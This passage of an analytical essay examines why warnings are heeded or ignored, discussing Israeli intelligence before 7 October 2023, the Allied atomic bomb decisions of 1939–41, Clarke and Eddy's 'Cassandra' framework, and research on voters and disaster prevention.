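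Halevi and Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, spoke during the night and decided not to raise the alert for the 671 soldiers with the Gaza Division. Southern Command planned to increase aerial surveillance the next day. Officers did not tell the troops about the signs, because a visible reaction might have shown Hamas how Israel collected its intelligence. The offices of Netanyahu and the defence minister received word of the developments, but their military secretaries did not wake them before the attack began at 6:29.

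Unlike the American agencies before 11 September, Israeli intelligence had a list of signs to look for. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* describes an "indicators and warnings model", a set of anomalies that together would suggest an attack. One intelligence officer consulted it as soon as he heard about the SIM cards. But the signs that night did not lead to even the lowest level of intelligence alert.

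The comparison with the previous year may have misled Israeli officers. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel learned during the war from captured documents and prisoners that Hamas had come close to invading in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. If Hamas activated the earlier SIM cards for the attack it nearly launched in October 2022, that activation was a sign of real danger, and the officers were wrong to take it as proof that such signs were harmless.

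The military's investigators found "a rigid mindset" that night rather than negligence, and thought that someone with the full picture would probably have raised the alert. They knew the outcome, so they may have overestimated how alarming the full picture would have looked. Their finding that nobody had it is more reliable. The air force's commander heard nothing, and the head of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, knew of the signs but did not join the discussion.

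### Deterrence, the fence and junior soldiers

The most common explanation is that officers believed Israel had deterred Hamas. Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) quotes a summary in which the military blames an assumption that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". Hamas deliberately encouraged this belief, for example by negotiating for permits for Palestinians to work in Israel, which Israeli officials took as a sign that it wanted quiet. Officials also thought Hamas could send only a few dozen fighters across the border.

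The belief that Hamas did not want a war worked much like the Concept of 1973, because it implied that Hamas's invasion plan was only an aspiration. But the Concept had once been correct, whereas the military later found that Hamas had been preparing plans to defeat the Gaza Division since 2016. In the JNS article *There was no focal point on Oct 7*, a military official said there had been no deep discussion of the question "What if we are wrong?"

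Stein (2024) argues that the psychological and organisational causes of the surprise have to be understood within the worldviews and political priorities of the time. That would help explain why the army, the Shin Bet and the political leadership all made the same mistake.

According to Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, a Hamas commander named Raad Saad developed the Jericho Wall plan in response to the underground barrier that Israel was building against tunnels. The plan was to attack above ground, where Israel relied on cameras and remote-controlled guns that drones could disable.

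Israel's reliance on technology also affected its intelligence. Unit 8200 concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and chose not to track lower-ranking commanders, so it missed much of the activity on the last night. Israel National News reported that Roni Numa, the retired general who led the review of Jericho Wall, said he was shocked to find that some serious people had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts. All this helps explain why the border defences collapsed so quickly. It does less to explain why the warnings were dismissed, since Unit 8200 had itself uncovered the plan and noticed the July exercise.

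The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures* blames the hierarchy of military intelligence for a lack of respect for women and junior staff. V.'s rank probably limited how far her warning travelled. But officers had also dismissed the captured plan, which did not depend on the word of any junior soldier, and low rank cannot explain why an officer who wrote directly to the country's leaders had no more success. V. was not obviously a novice, since the New York Times calls her a veteran analyst, although Lawfare describes her as young. Showing that sex made a difference would require finding similar reports from men that officers took more seriously.

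### The devil's advocate unit

That officer led the unit that Israel had created within its military intelligence directorate after 1973 to argue against the directorate's prevailing view. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite is more likely. Its head could send papers to commanders and ministers and speak in the directorate's debates, but could not order an alert.

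The unit was one of several reforms. Mossad and the Shin Bet also gained their own analysts, who could take their estimates and raw intelligence directly to political leaders. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, argues that this diversity of opinion gradually gave way to consensus again. The devil's advocate unit had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander, and Bar thinks it had lost its relevance by October 2023. *Devil's Advocate*, an article in the Israeli military's journal *Maarachot*, criticizes the official term for the work, "intelligence control", because it sounds mechanical and makes people think of stubborn criticism made in hindsight.

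The unit's head nevertheless sent out papers on 21 and 26 September 2023 arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He thought Hamas was alarmed by progress towards normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia, and by signs that its rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering. He repeated the argument at the directorate's annual strategic assessment on 26 September and in front of Haliva the next day.

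This account comes from a letter he wrote on 3 December, after the attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. A state inquiry could easily check the dates and the distribution list, but it would be harder to establish how forcefully he made the case.

The "confrontation" he warned of could have meant another exchange of rockets, and the published parts of his letter do not mention Jericho Wall. In July, V. described the plan and Hamas's growing ability but did not challenge the belief about what Sinwar wanted. Together they had a motive, a plan and evidence of preparation, but nobody seems to have combined the two arguments.

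Commanders also heard from other official sceptics. Southern Command had set up red teams to question its assumptions about Hamas, and at the end of September these teams largely agreed with the prevailing view that Sinwar was pragmatic and did not want escalation. A commander who read their conclusions in the same week as the unit's papers could reasonably have thought that the red teams had already tested this view. Betts's objection to devil's advocates also applies, because readers knew that the unit's job was to disagree.

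### The case for the officers

All armies write plans that they never use. Israel had collected several versions of Hamas's attack plans over the years, and none had led to an invasion. Some Israeli officers thought an invasion would be disastrous for Hamas. Saad, who developed Jericho Wall, thought so too. He opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and destroy Hamas, and he lost his post after disagreeing with Sinwar.

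More alerts would not necessarily have made the danger clearer. If Israel had reinforced the border in April 2023, Hamas might well have postponed its attack anyway, and the reinforcement would have looked as wasteful as the Blue-White alert did in 1973.

These arguments are a good defence of officers' failure to predict the attack, but not of their failure to prepare for it. Even a small chance that Hamas would use the plan justified telling the chief of staff about it, protecting the cameras against drones and keeping more soldiers on duty during the holiday. Waking the Gaza Division on the night before the attack would have had little downside, and the investigators concluded that Israel could have raised its readiness without exposing its sources. Officials privately conceded to the New York Times that significant reinforcements could have blunted the attack or possibly prevented it.

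By Grønning and Stenslie's definition, this was mainly a detection failure. Haliva admitted days after the attack that his directorate had "failed to warn". But if ministers received the papers from the devil's advocate, they had at least some strategic warning, and their failure to respond also needs explaining.

### The inquiries

The military published its first main investigations in February 2025. A panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed 25 inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* reports that the panel concluded in November 2025 that the surprise did not come from a lack of information but "quite the opposite".

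Critics complained that Turgeman's panel had not investigated the handling of the 2018 and 2022 plans. Eyal Zamir, Halevi's successor, therefore set up Numa's team. The Jerusalem Post noted that Zamir, a former head of Southern Command, could himself be a subject of the investigation. The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel* reported that the team had two months to finish. Numa was still investigating in July 2026, and his mandate did not cover political leaders.

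A state commission of inquiry could summon and question those leaders. The president of the Supreme Court would appoint its members. Netanyahu opposed such a commission, and in July 2026 his coalition advanced a bill for a six-member committee instead (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*). In September the High Court postponed its decision on petitions for a state commission until after the coming election (Bandel, 2026, *High Court*).

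Netanyahu's bloc lost that election in October. On 25 November the new parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to create a five-member state commission, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7*. The commission would examine events from August 2014 to January 2026. The bill must pass three more readings, and the commission would then have a year to publish an interim report, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026).

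## The atomic bomb warnings of 1939 to 1941, which were acted on

In 1939 a few refugee physicists warned the American government that Germany might build an atomic bomb, a weapon nobody had yet made. They had much less evidence than the Israeli officers of 2023, who had a copy of Hamas's attack plan. Even so, Britain and the United States were both working towards an atomic bomb by the end of 1941.

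### Szilard, Einstein and Sachs

At the end of 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction.

Officials had good reason to doubt that anything practical would follow. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of practical use as "moonshine" in 1933, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010). In March 1939 Enrico Fermi, who was studying chain reactions at Columbia University, met representatives of the US Navy. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, they expressed interest and asked him to keep them informed, but nothing else came of the meeting.

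Fermi's Hungarian colleague Leo Szilard was afraid that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, the most important source. In July he visited Albert Einstein, who knew the queen of Belgium, to ask for help warning the Belgians. Szilard then met Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of President Franklin Roosevelt, who promised to take a letter to Roosevelt in person.

The *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (Einstein, 1939), signed on 2 August, was cautious. Einstein thought a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was almost certain in the near future, but a powerful bomb was only "conceivable". The bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, though a boat could carry it into a port. He noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He asked only for an official contact for the physicists, attention to the supply of ore, and help in finding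 money for experiments, partly from private donors.

Then war broke out in Europe, and Sachs could not see Roosevelt until 11 October. He insisted on presenting the matter aloud because he thought public figures had too much to read already to take in another document. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next day. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), Roosevelt understood that the aim was "to see the Nazis don't blow us up". On 19 October he wrote to Einstein that he had set up a board to investigate (Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*).

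### A committee and $6,000

Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the new Uranium Committee. On 1 November its members reported that a bomb was possible and recommended buying 50 tons of uranium oxide and four tons of graphite. In February 1940 the army and navy provided $6,000. By November the physicists had spent only about $3,200 of it.

This was a reasonable way to begin, because when a warning is doubtful, it is usually worth making a cheap measurement that shows whether to spend more. In 1939, Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". He and Szilard wanted to build a pile of uranium and graphite that might generate power but would be far too big for a weapon, and they first had to find out whether graphite absorbed too many neutrons.

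The committee's later slowness is harder to defend. In April 1940 its members discussed a report that Germany had devoted a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin to uranium research. They generally agreed that the work should go faster, but made no definite recommendations while waiting for the graphite results. In June Roosevelt placed the committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, who barred foreign-born scientists from membership for security reasons. By November 1941 the government had approved about $300,000 for uranium research, compared with several million dollars for a single radar laboratory, as Smyth points out.

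### What Frisch and Peierls calculated

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were refugees working at the University of Birmingham in England. Earlier discussions of a uranium bomb had mostly concerned natural uranium, more than 99 per cent of which is the isotope uranium-238. The French physicist Francis Perrin had estimated its *critical mass*, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, at about 40 tonnes. Slowing the neutrons makes fission more likely, but the reaction then takes so long that the bomb would burst before releasing much more energy than ordinary explosives do.

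Early in 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235, the isotope that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Frisch and Peierls (1940) gave the answer in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, a few pages that any nuclear physicist could follow.

They assumed that almost every neutron that hit a uranium-235 nucleus would split it and release 2.3 new neutrons on average. The distance a neutron travels before hitting a nucleus is

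λ = 1/(*nσ*),

where *n* is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre and *σ* is the cross-section, the effective target area of each nucleus. They took *σ* to be 10⁻²³ square centimetres and the density of the metal to be 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which makes λ 2.6 centimetres. In a small sphere, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to continue. Frisch and Peierls found that the production of new neutrons balances the escape when the radius is 0.8λ, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

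The reaction would also be fast enough for much of the energy to come out before the metal flew apart, because each generation of neutrons would take less than three billionths of a second. A five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite.

Frisch and Peierls also proposed a way to separate uranium-235 from the heavier isotope. The two are chemically identical, but a gas containing the lighter one drifts towards a hot surface. They estimated that about 100,000 tubes using this effect would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, enough for the one-kilogram bomb they proposed every ten days.

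Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass, about 600 grams, was badly wrong. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms and attributes the error to too large a cross-section. This made the radius too small by a factor of about four and, because mass depends on the cube of the radius, the mass too small by a factor of more than seventy. But an aircraft can also carry 46 kilograms, so their conclusion still held. In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed calls the analysis "fundamentally sound". Frisch and Peierls had also identified the critical size as their main uncertainty, and said that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle it.

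Frisch and Peierls thought Germany might be developing the bomb, since the relevant physics was public, but that perhaps nobody there had realized it was possible. They suggested looking for German purchases of uranium and finding out what Klaus Clusius, the inventor of the separation method, was doing. American agencies made no similar list of signs for suicide hijackings before September 2001.

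### The MAUD report and the safe in Washington

Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, sent the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who led the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard had earlier put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1. He asked the physicist George Thomson to form a group to examine the idea, although Thomson had given up on it because of his own experiments with natural uranium. The group, code-named the MAUD Committee, first met in April 1940. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not be members, but Thomson arranged for them to act as consultants.

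Researchers at four universities then checked the calculation. New measurements showed that the cross-section was smaller than Frisch and Peierls had assumed, but the critical mass was still only about eight kilograms. This work led to the MAUD Committee's *Use of Uranium for a Bomb*, completed in July 1941. The committee's members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief", but they now expected a bomb with 25 pounds of uranium-235 to equal 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a separation plant would cost about £5 million and thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Britain authorised a bomb program in August.

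In Washington, Bush had meanwhile asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the American work. In May 1941 its reviewers concluded that a bomb was unlikely before 1945, and on 11 July a second panel could promise no immediate applications. These reviews alone gave Bush little reason to move uranium ahead of radar, but a few days after the second one he received a draft of the MAUD report.

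The best-known part of the story concerns the copy sent to Briggs. The British had been sending him papers and were puzzled to get almost no reply. Oliphant flew to the United States in August and learned, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes him, that this "inarticulate and unimpressive" man had put them in his safe without showing them to his committee. According to Physics Today's *Marcus Laurence Elwin Mark Oliphant*, he did so because the United States was "not at war".

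This overstates how close the warning came to being lost, because Bush and his colleague James Conant had already seen the draft. The papers in the safe probably did not include the final report, since the museum dates their dispatch to about March and Physics Today dates it to about June. Thomson gave Conant the official version on 3 October.

Oliphant contributed mainly by urging American physicists to act. He told the Uranium Committee to concentrate on a bomb rather than power plants, and then went to see Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley. In September, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who had led the first Academy review, urged Conant to order a third. However, Lawrence had been complaining about the slow pace since early that year, so he might have pressed for another review without Oliphant's visit.

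On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace, and stressed how uncertain they were. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible with research and development but to come back to him before starting production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Reed notes that the official historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson treat this meeting as the fundamental decision to proceed. The meeting took place almost two years after Sachs first saw Roosevelt, and two months before Pearl Harbor.

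In November the third Academy panel largely confirmed the British conclusions, though it estimated the critical mass at anywhere from 2 to 100 kilograms. The first bomb exploded in a test in July 1945, about a year and a half later than predicted in the British report that had encouraged Bush. The American reviewers who discouraged him had been right about the date.

### Why officials acted

People credit access and prestige for this success, but both were present earlier and were not enough. Sachs had excellent access to Roosevelt, and Einstein had unmatched prestige, but together they obtained only a committee and $6,000. Access could not make up for the lack of any estimate of how big a bomb would be. Rajan was in a similar position in 2005, when he spoke to the world's leading central bankers but could not tell them how large the losses might be or where they would fall.

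The calculation was not enough by itself either. Briggs had British papers on the bomb and did nothing with them, but Bush took the findings to the president within three months. Bush had much more power to act, because from June 1941 he ran the new Office of Scientific Research and Development and reported directly to Roosevelt. Briggs led a committee that had depended on the armed services for money.

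The calculation let sceptics convince themselves. Tizard and Thomson could have other physicists measure the cross-section and see whether the answer still held, so they did not have to trust two foreigners whom the government had kept out of other war work. By the time the report reached Washington, it carried the authority of a distinguished group whom Bush and Conant respected, which Gosling considers important. European ministers in early 2022 had no comparable way to test what the Americans told them about Putin's intentions.

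Personal trust also mattered. The historian Darren Holden, quoted in the Australian Academy of Science's *How an Australian kick-started the American atomic bomb project*, attributes the Allies' success partly to "social networks built on friendship and trust" among scientists. Oliphant could talk to Lawrence as a friend, and Lawrence could reach Conant. This fits Meyer's finding that effective warners tend to have earned the recipient's trust. But Oliphant could not persuade Briggs, and his case in 1941 was much more definite than Szilard's in 1939.

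Fear of Germany made delay look dangerous even to people who doubted that a bomb would work. Frisch and Peierls argued that it would be too late to start building a bomb once Germany was known to have one. This fear was not enough on its own, since Roosevelt understood the German danger in October 1939 and the work still went slowly. The fear probably had more effect after the MAUD report made a bomb seem possible during the current war. Bush's new powers, the British findings and the spread of the war all came within a few months, so this case alone cannot show how much each contributed.

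### A rival who was not close

Germany made hardly any progress towards a bomb during the war, according to Gosling, but the Allies did not learn this until 1944. The signs that had worried them were mostly real. Germany had stopped the uranium sales, put scientists to work in Berlin and tried to obtain heavy water, which can slow neutrons in a reactor. As with Iraq's aluminium tubes, these facts were compatible with a bomb program but did not show that one was making progress. The MAUD Committee recognised that heavy water was unlikely to be of immediate use in the war.

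The physicists were therefore right that a bomb was possible but wrong, or at least too worried, about who would build it. Their mistake was more excusable than the one about Iraq because they had said openly that Germany might not be working on a bomb at all. But the mistake still had large consequences. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

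The response also makes this case a limited guide to other warnings. Roosevelt and the British government responded to the danger of a German bomb by building their own. A new weapon suited governments that were at war or preparing for it, and the MAUD Committee pointed out that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first. A regulator who restricts mortgage lending gets nothing comparable if the warning proves false. The response also did not keep the weapon from spreading. Soviet spies obtained the MAUD report, which helped persuade Stalin to start his own program.

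Szilard later gave a warning that was not acted on. In 1945, when he no longer feared a German bomb, he drafted a petition and circulated it among the project's scientists to try to prevent the use of the American bomb against Japan. Although he was by then a founder of a successful program rather than an unknown refugee, neither President Harry Truman nor Secretary of War Henry Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

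## Traits of ignored warners and of their audiences

Szilard's success in 1939 and failure in 1945 show that whether officials listen depends on more than the warner's character or standing, though many explanations of ignored warnings begin there. The best-known scheme, in *Warnings* (2017) by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, also covers the audience. Clarke and Eddy, who both worked on the National Security Council staff, call an expert whose accurate warning goes unheeded a "Cassandra", after the Trojan princess in Greek myth who foresaw disasters but could not make anyone believe her.

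### Clarke and Eddy's scheme

Clarke and Eddy began with seven disasters or kinds of disaster that they believed an expert had predicted. These were Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, mining disasters in West Virginia, the rise of the Islamic State group, Bernard Madoff's fraud and the financial crisis of 2008. They looked for features the cases shared and arrived at 24 factors, which they grouped under four headings.

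Clarke told Big Think that the first heading, the warner, is the most important. A typical Cassandra is a recognised expert who has never predicted a disaster before and works from data, often collected by their own program. Cassandras see a pattern that their colleagues miss and feel personally responsible for telling people about it. They also tend to be anxious and to question what others accept. Many are off-putting, though Eddy says on Altucher's podcast, *Secrets in Life*, that not all of them are.

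The second heading covers the decision-maker. So many people may share responsibility that none of them has to act ("diffusion of responsibility"). Leaders usually take office with their own plans and resent anything that interrupts them ("agenda inertia"). They may lack the training to follow the evidence ("complexity mismatch") or object to the remedy on ideological grounds, for example because it means higher taxes. They may also order only a study or some token measure ("satisficing").

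The third heading covers the issue being warned about. Clarke emphasizes what he calls "first occurrence syndrome", the tendency to doubt that something will happen because it has not happened in living memory. At an event covered in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he gave the example of New Orleans, which had never flooded as badly as it did in 2005. A danger can also seem too large to deal with or too outlandish to take seriously; Clarke says people giggle when he asks them about asteroids.

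The last heading covers the warner's critics. Clarke asks whether they dispute the warner's data or simply reject the warning, and whether anyone is paying them, as tobacco companies paid experts to deny that smoking was harmful. Some critics show "scientific reticence", an unwillingness to draw a conclusion before the usual experimental proof exists.

Clarke and Eddy's "Cassandra coefficient" combines ratings of individual factors. Users rate each factor high, medium, low or absent, according to IBM. Garber (2017), in a review of *Warnings*, notes that Clarke and Eddy offer no formula for combining the ratings and rely on the analyst's judgment.

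The coefficient combines two questions, whether the warner is probably right and whether people will probably ignore the warning. The warner's expertise helps answer the first. Diffuse responsibility affects only the second, because a committee with no clear leader will neglect false warnings as readily as true ones. A doubtful warning that reaches a badly organised agency could therefore score as high as a sound warning that reaches a well-organised one.

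### Scoring the warnings about Madoff

Madoff, a New York financier, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones, until it collapsed in December 2008. Harry Markopolos, a quantitative analyst from Boston, had been warning the SEC about it for years. By Clarke's account, he went to the agency six times with formulas and charts, but the lawyers he spoke to did not understand them. Eddy, who interviewed Markopolos, told Altucher that SEC staff also found him obnoxious.

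Markopolos matches the first heading almost perfectly, but the other three are harder to score. Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, by a professional investor, checks all 24 factors and finds that ten support the warning, eight clearly do not, and six are unclear. Its ratings by heading are high for the warner, moderate for the decision-makers, and low for the issue and the critics. First occurrence syndrome did not apply because Ponzi schemes were not new, and diffusion of responsibility did not apply because investigating such frauds was plainly the SEC's job.

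The reviewer concluded that the scheme would have given Markopolos's warnings a somewhat low priority, even though Madoff's fraud is one of the cases from which Clarke and Eddy derived it. The reviewer concedes that Clarke and Eddy would probably score the case differently, but a method that depends so much on who applies it cannot settle an argument about a new warning.

The reviewer also doubts that complexity was the real obstacle. Many people in finance distrusted Madoff, and some suggested simple ways to catch him lying. One piece of Markopolos's evidence needed no advanced mathematics. Madoff claimed to trade $60 billion worth of options, more than the whole market contained, and the SEC could have checked this against the market's own figures.

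### The cases compared

The table lists the main cases from the preceding sections. Its entries are simplified, and some, such as the cost of acting, are judgments.

| Case | Warner | How specific | Precedent | Cost of acting | What the audience believed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Stark, head of the US Navy | War within days; Hawaii not named | Taranto, 1940 | Moderate | Japan would strike farther south or west | Commanders prepared for the wrong dangers |
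| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | A lieutenant; the army's chief of staff; the head of Mossad | Attack across the canal; no date until the last day | Fighting across the canal until 1970 | High: calling up reserves | Egypt would not fight without better aircraft and missiles | Not believed until the last morning |
| Derivatives, 1998 | Born, head of a small agency | Weakness described; no forecast | Large losses, but no general crisis | Legal uncertainty; trading might move abroad | Traders could protect themselves | Congress blocked her inquiry |
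| Al-Qaeda, 2001 | Clarke; Tenet, director of central intelligence | Major attack soon; no place or method | Smaller attacks | Low for cockpit doors; very high for invading Afghanistan | The attack would probably come abroad | Strong response abroad, weak at home |
| Banking, 2005 | Rajan, chief economist of the IMF | Small chance of a meltdown; no date | Older bank runs | Low for some rules; high for a sharp rise in interest rates | Markets had spread the risk | Rejected in public |
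| Ukraine, 2022 | American and British governments | Routes and targets; unreliable dates | Crimea, 2014 | High for Kyiv | Putin would not attempt something so unwise | Most governments unconvinced until the end |
| Hamas, 2023 | V., a non-commissioned officer; the head of the devil's advocate unit | Detailed plan; no date | Much smaller raids | Low | Israel had deterred Hamas | Dismissed |
| Atomic bomb, 1940–41 | Frisch and Peierls, refugee physicists | Size of the bomb and a way to make it | None | Low at first, then very high | A bomb was impractical | Believed, after checking |
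| Iraq's weapons, 2002 (false) | The CIA and most other agencies | Quantities and programs | Iraq's weapons before 1991 | Low for inspections; very high for war | Iraq was hiding weapons | Believed |

Most of the ignored warners were insiders. Tenet, Born and Rajan held senior posts, and the warning to Kyiv came from two allied governments. In 1973 even the chief of staff failed to persuade his colleagues. V. and the Israeli lieutenant, Siman-Tov, were much closer to the stereotype of the powerless junior. But Frisch and Peierls succeeded despite having the least official standing of anyone in the table.

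The evidence that abrasiveness causes warners to be dismissed is weaker. Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence, told the same MIT audience that many warners "have a special talent for burning bridges". Gramlich did not burn bridges; he took his proposal on subprime lending only to Greenspan, in private. Clarke observes that people become more strident when others ignore them, so abrasiveness may often be a result of dismissal rather than its cause.

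Clarke's rule that a Cassandra must never have predicted a disaster before is sensible, since someone who predicts one every year will eventually be right. But the rule would have counted against Elazar in October 1973 and the American agencies in 2022, both of whom were right after well-known false alarms.

First occurrence syndrome helps to explain the response to al-Qaeda. In *Warnings*, Clarke says that the Bush administration could not really believe in an attack from within the United States because there had never been one like it. Precedent made less difference in other cases. The raid on Taranto did not lead American commanders to protect their fleet. British scientists, who could check the calculation for themselves, took the atomic bomb seriously within weeks even though it had no precedent.

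Complexity mismatch hardly appears in the table. Greenspan and Summers could follow Rajan's argument, and Israeli officers understood Hamas's plan. It may have mattered more in 2002, when policymakers could not easily judge the technical dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes for themselves, but in that case it favoured a false warning.

Being more specific did not reliably help a warning either. Israel had about 40 pages of Hamas's plan, and the Americans knew which airport Russia meant to seize. The high cost of acting gave Zelensky a reason to hesitate, but cost cannot explain why officials in other cases neglected cheap measures such as stronger cockpit doors or checks on borrowers' incomes.

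The most consistent feature across the cases is a specific belief about the enemy, the market or the technology that made the warning seem improbable. Every case has it except Iraq, where officials' beliefs made the warning seem more probable than it was. An audience's existing beliefs are therefore a fairly good guide to which warnings it will accept, but not to which warnings are true.

### What voters reward

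Elected leaders may gain little from preventing a disaster even if they believe the warning. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American counties' votes in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there on natural disasters. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. Its model allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so the estimates depend on how spending and votes changed within each county.

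Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Increasing relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and the researchers estimated that every $27,000 of relief gained one extra vote. Only payments made directly to individuals had this effect. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

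Preparedness nevertheless seems to have been a good investment. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105 per cent fall in the next cycle's damage, about $49.4 million. That is a saving of $7.37 for each dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra put the saving at about $15 when they included later years, using an interest rate of 4 per cent and assuming that the investments lost 6 per cent of their value a year.

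Given the standard error on the 0.105 per cent, the first saving could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The figures are also averages, and the next dollar would save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects.

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters seem interested only in disaster relief, not prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) reply that election results cannot show what voters prefer if voters do not know what the government has spent on prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69 per cent preferred prevention and 20 per cent preferred relief. Respondents may have chosen the answer that sounded more responsible, but Gilens and colleagues also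 found that ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as others.

Both findings can be true, because a flood that does no damage makes no news, so a politician may get no credit for preventing it even from voters who would have approved of the spending. Politicians also seem to misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a survey experiment in which state legislators were more willing to spend on relief than on preparedness, although the public wanted more of both.

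The incentive to neglect prevention is probably stronger for novel threats than for floods, which voters have seen before. It cannot explain the behaviour of Zeira, Kimmel or the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who were not elected. Appointed officials have other reasons to hold back. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency (EEA), cite research on why regulators are slow to acknowledge a hazard. Once regulators acknowledge one, the public expects them to act and may ask why they did not act sooner, and the affected industry may accuse them of spreading hysteria.

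### Do false alarms look different?

The main objection to Clarke and Eddy's scheme is that they built it mostly from warnings they already knew to be true. They acknowledge in their introduction that most predictions of doom deserve to be ignored, and they briefly discuss a few failed ones, such as the forecasts of mass famine from the 1970s onwards. But they did not check how often people who made failed predictions were also confident experts with good data. The reviewer Bayesian Investor raises this objection to the book's example of an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. Thousands of similarly competent people warn about problems at one company or another, and the reviewer, who chooses investments for a living, ignores most of them because their good warnings look too much like their bad ones.

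The reviewer found one better comparison in the chapter on Fukushima. Several people had warned that Japan's tsunami defences were too low, and the operators of one nuclear site believed the warning and built adequate protection. The hazard was the same, so any difference between the warners would be informative. The only difference the reviewer could find in the book was that the successful warner seemed more confident, or perhaps louder.

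The American swine flu scare of 1976 shows how closely a false alarm can match the profile. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. David Sencer, the head of the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population. President Gerald Ford agreed and committed $135 million. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine, and it led to some deaths.

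Sencer was a recognised expert, worked from data and plainly felt responsible for raising the alarm, so he would have scored high under Clarke's most important heading. A member of the advisory committee had a more useful idea, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This plan did not require knowing whether Sencer was right. According to some experts, Sencer and a few colleagues discussed it during a break and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long.

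Clarke's question about the critics works better on Iraq. The Energy Department disputed the CIA's evidence about the tubes in detail rather than simply rejecting its theory, and that should have lowered confidence in the warning. However, Kohn also gave Rajan a detailed reply in 2005, so the same rule would have lowered confidence in a true warning.

Clarke also counts it in a warner's favour if other experts cannot prove the data wrong, but this is very weak evidence when a forecast cannot be tested yet. He told Big Think about a climate scientist who forecast a very rapid rise in sea level. Critics said the forecast did not follow the scientific method, and the scientist replied that he would have to melt Greenland to satisfy them. He may be right about sea level, but even if he is wrong, his critics cannot yet show it.

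Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, designed a fairer test using 31 controversies about the safety of technology from 1948 to 1971, including fluoridation, the pesticide DDT and birth control pills. Edward Lawless had collected them in a 1977 book, before scientists had settled many of the disputes. Mazur used later evidence to decide which warnings had proved valid. He then recorded what people could have seen at the start of each controversy, such as where the warning came from, its main supporters' biases and how the news media covered it.

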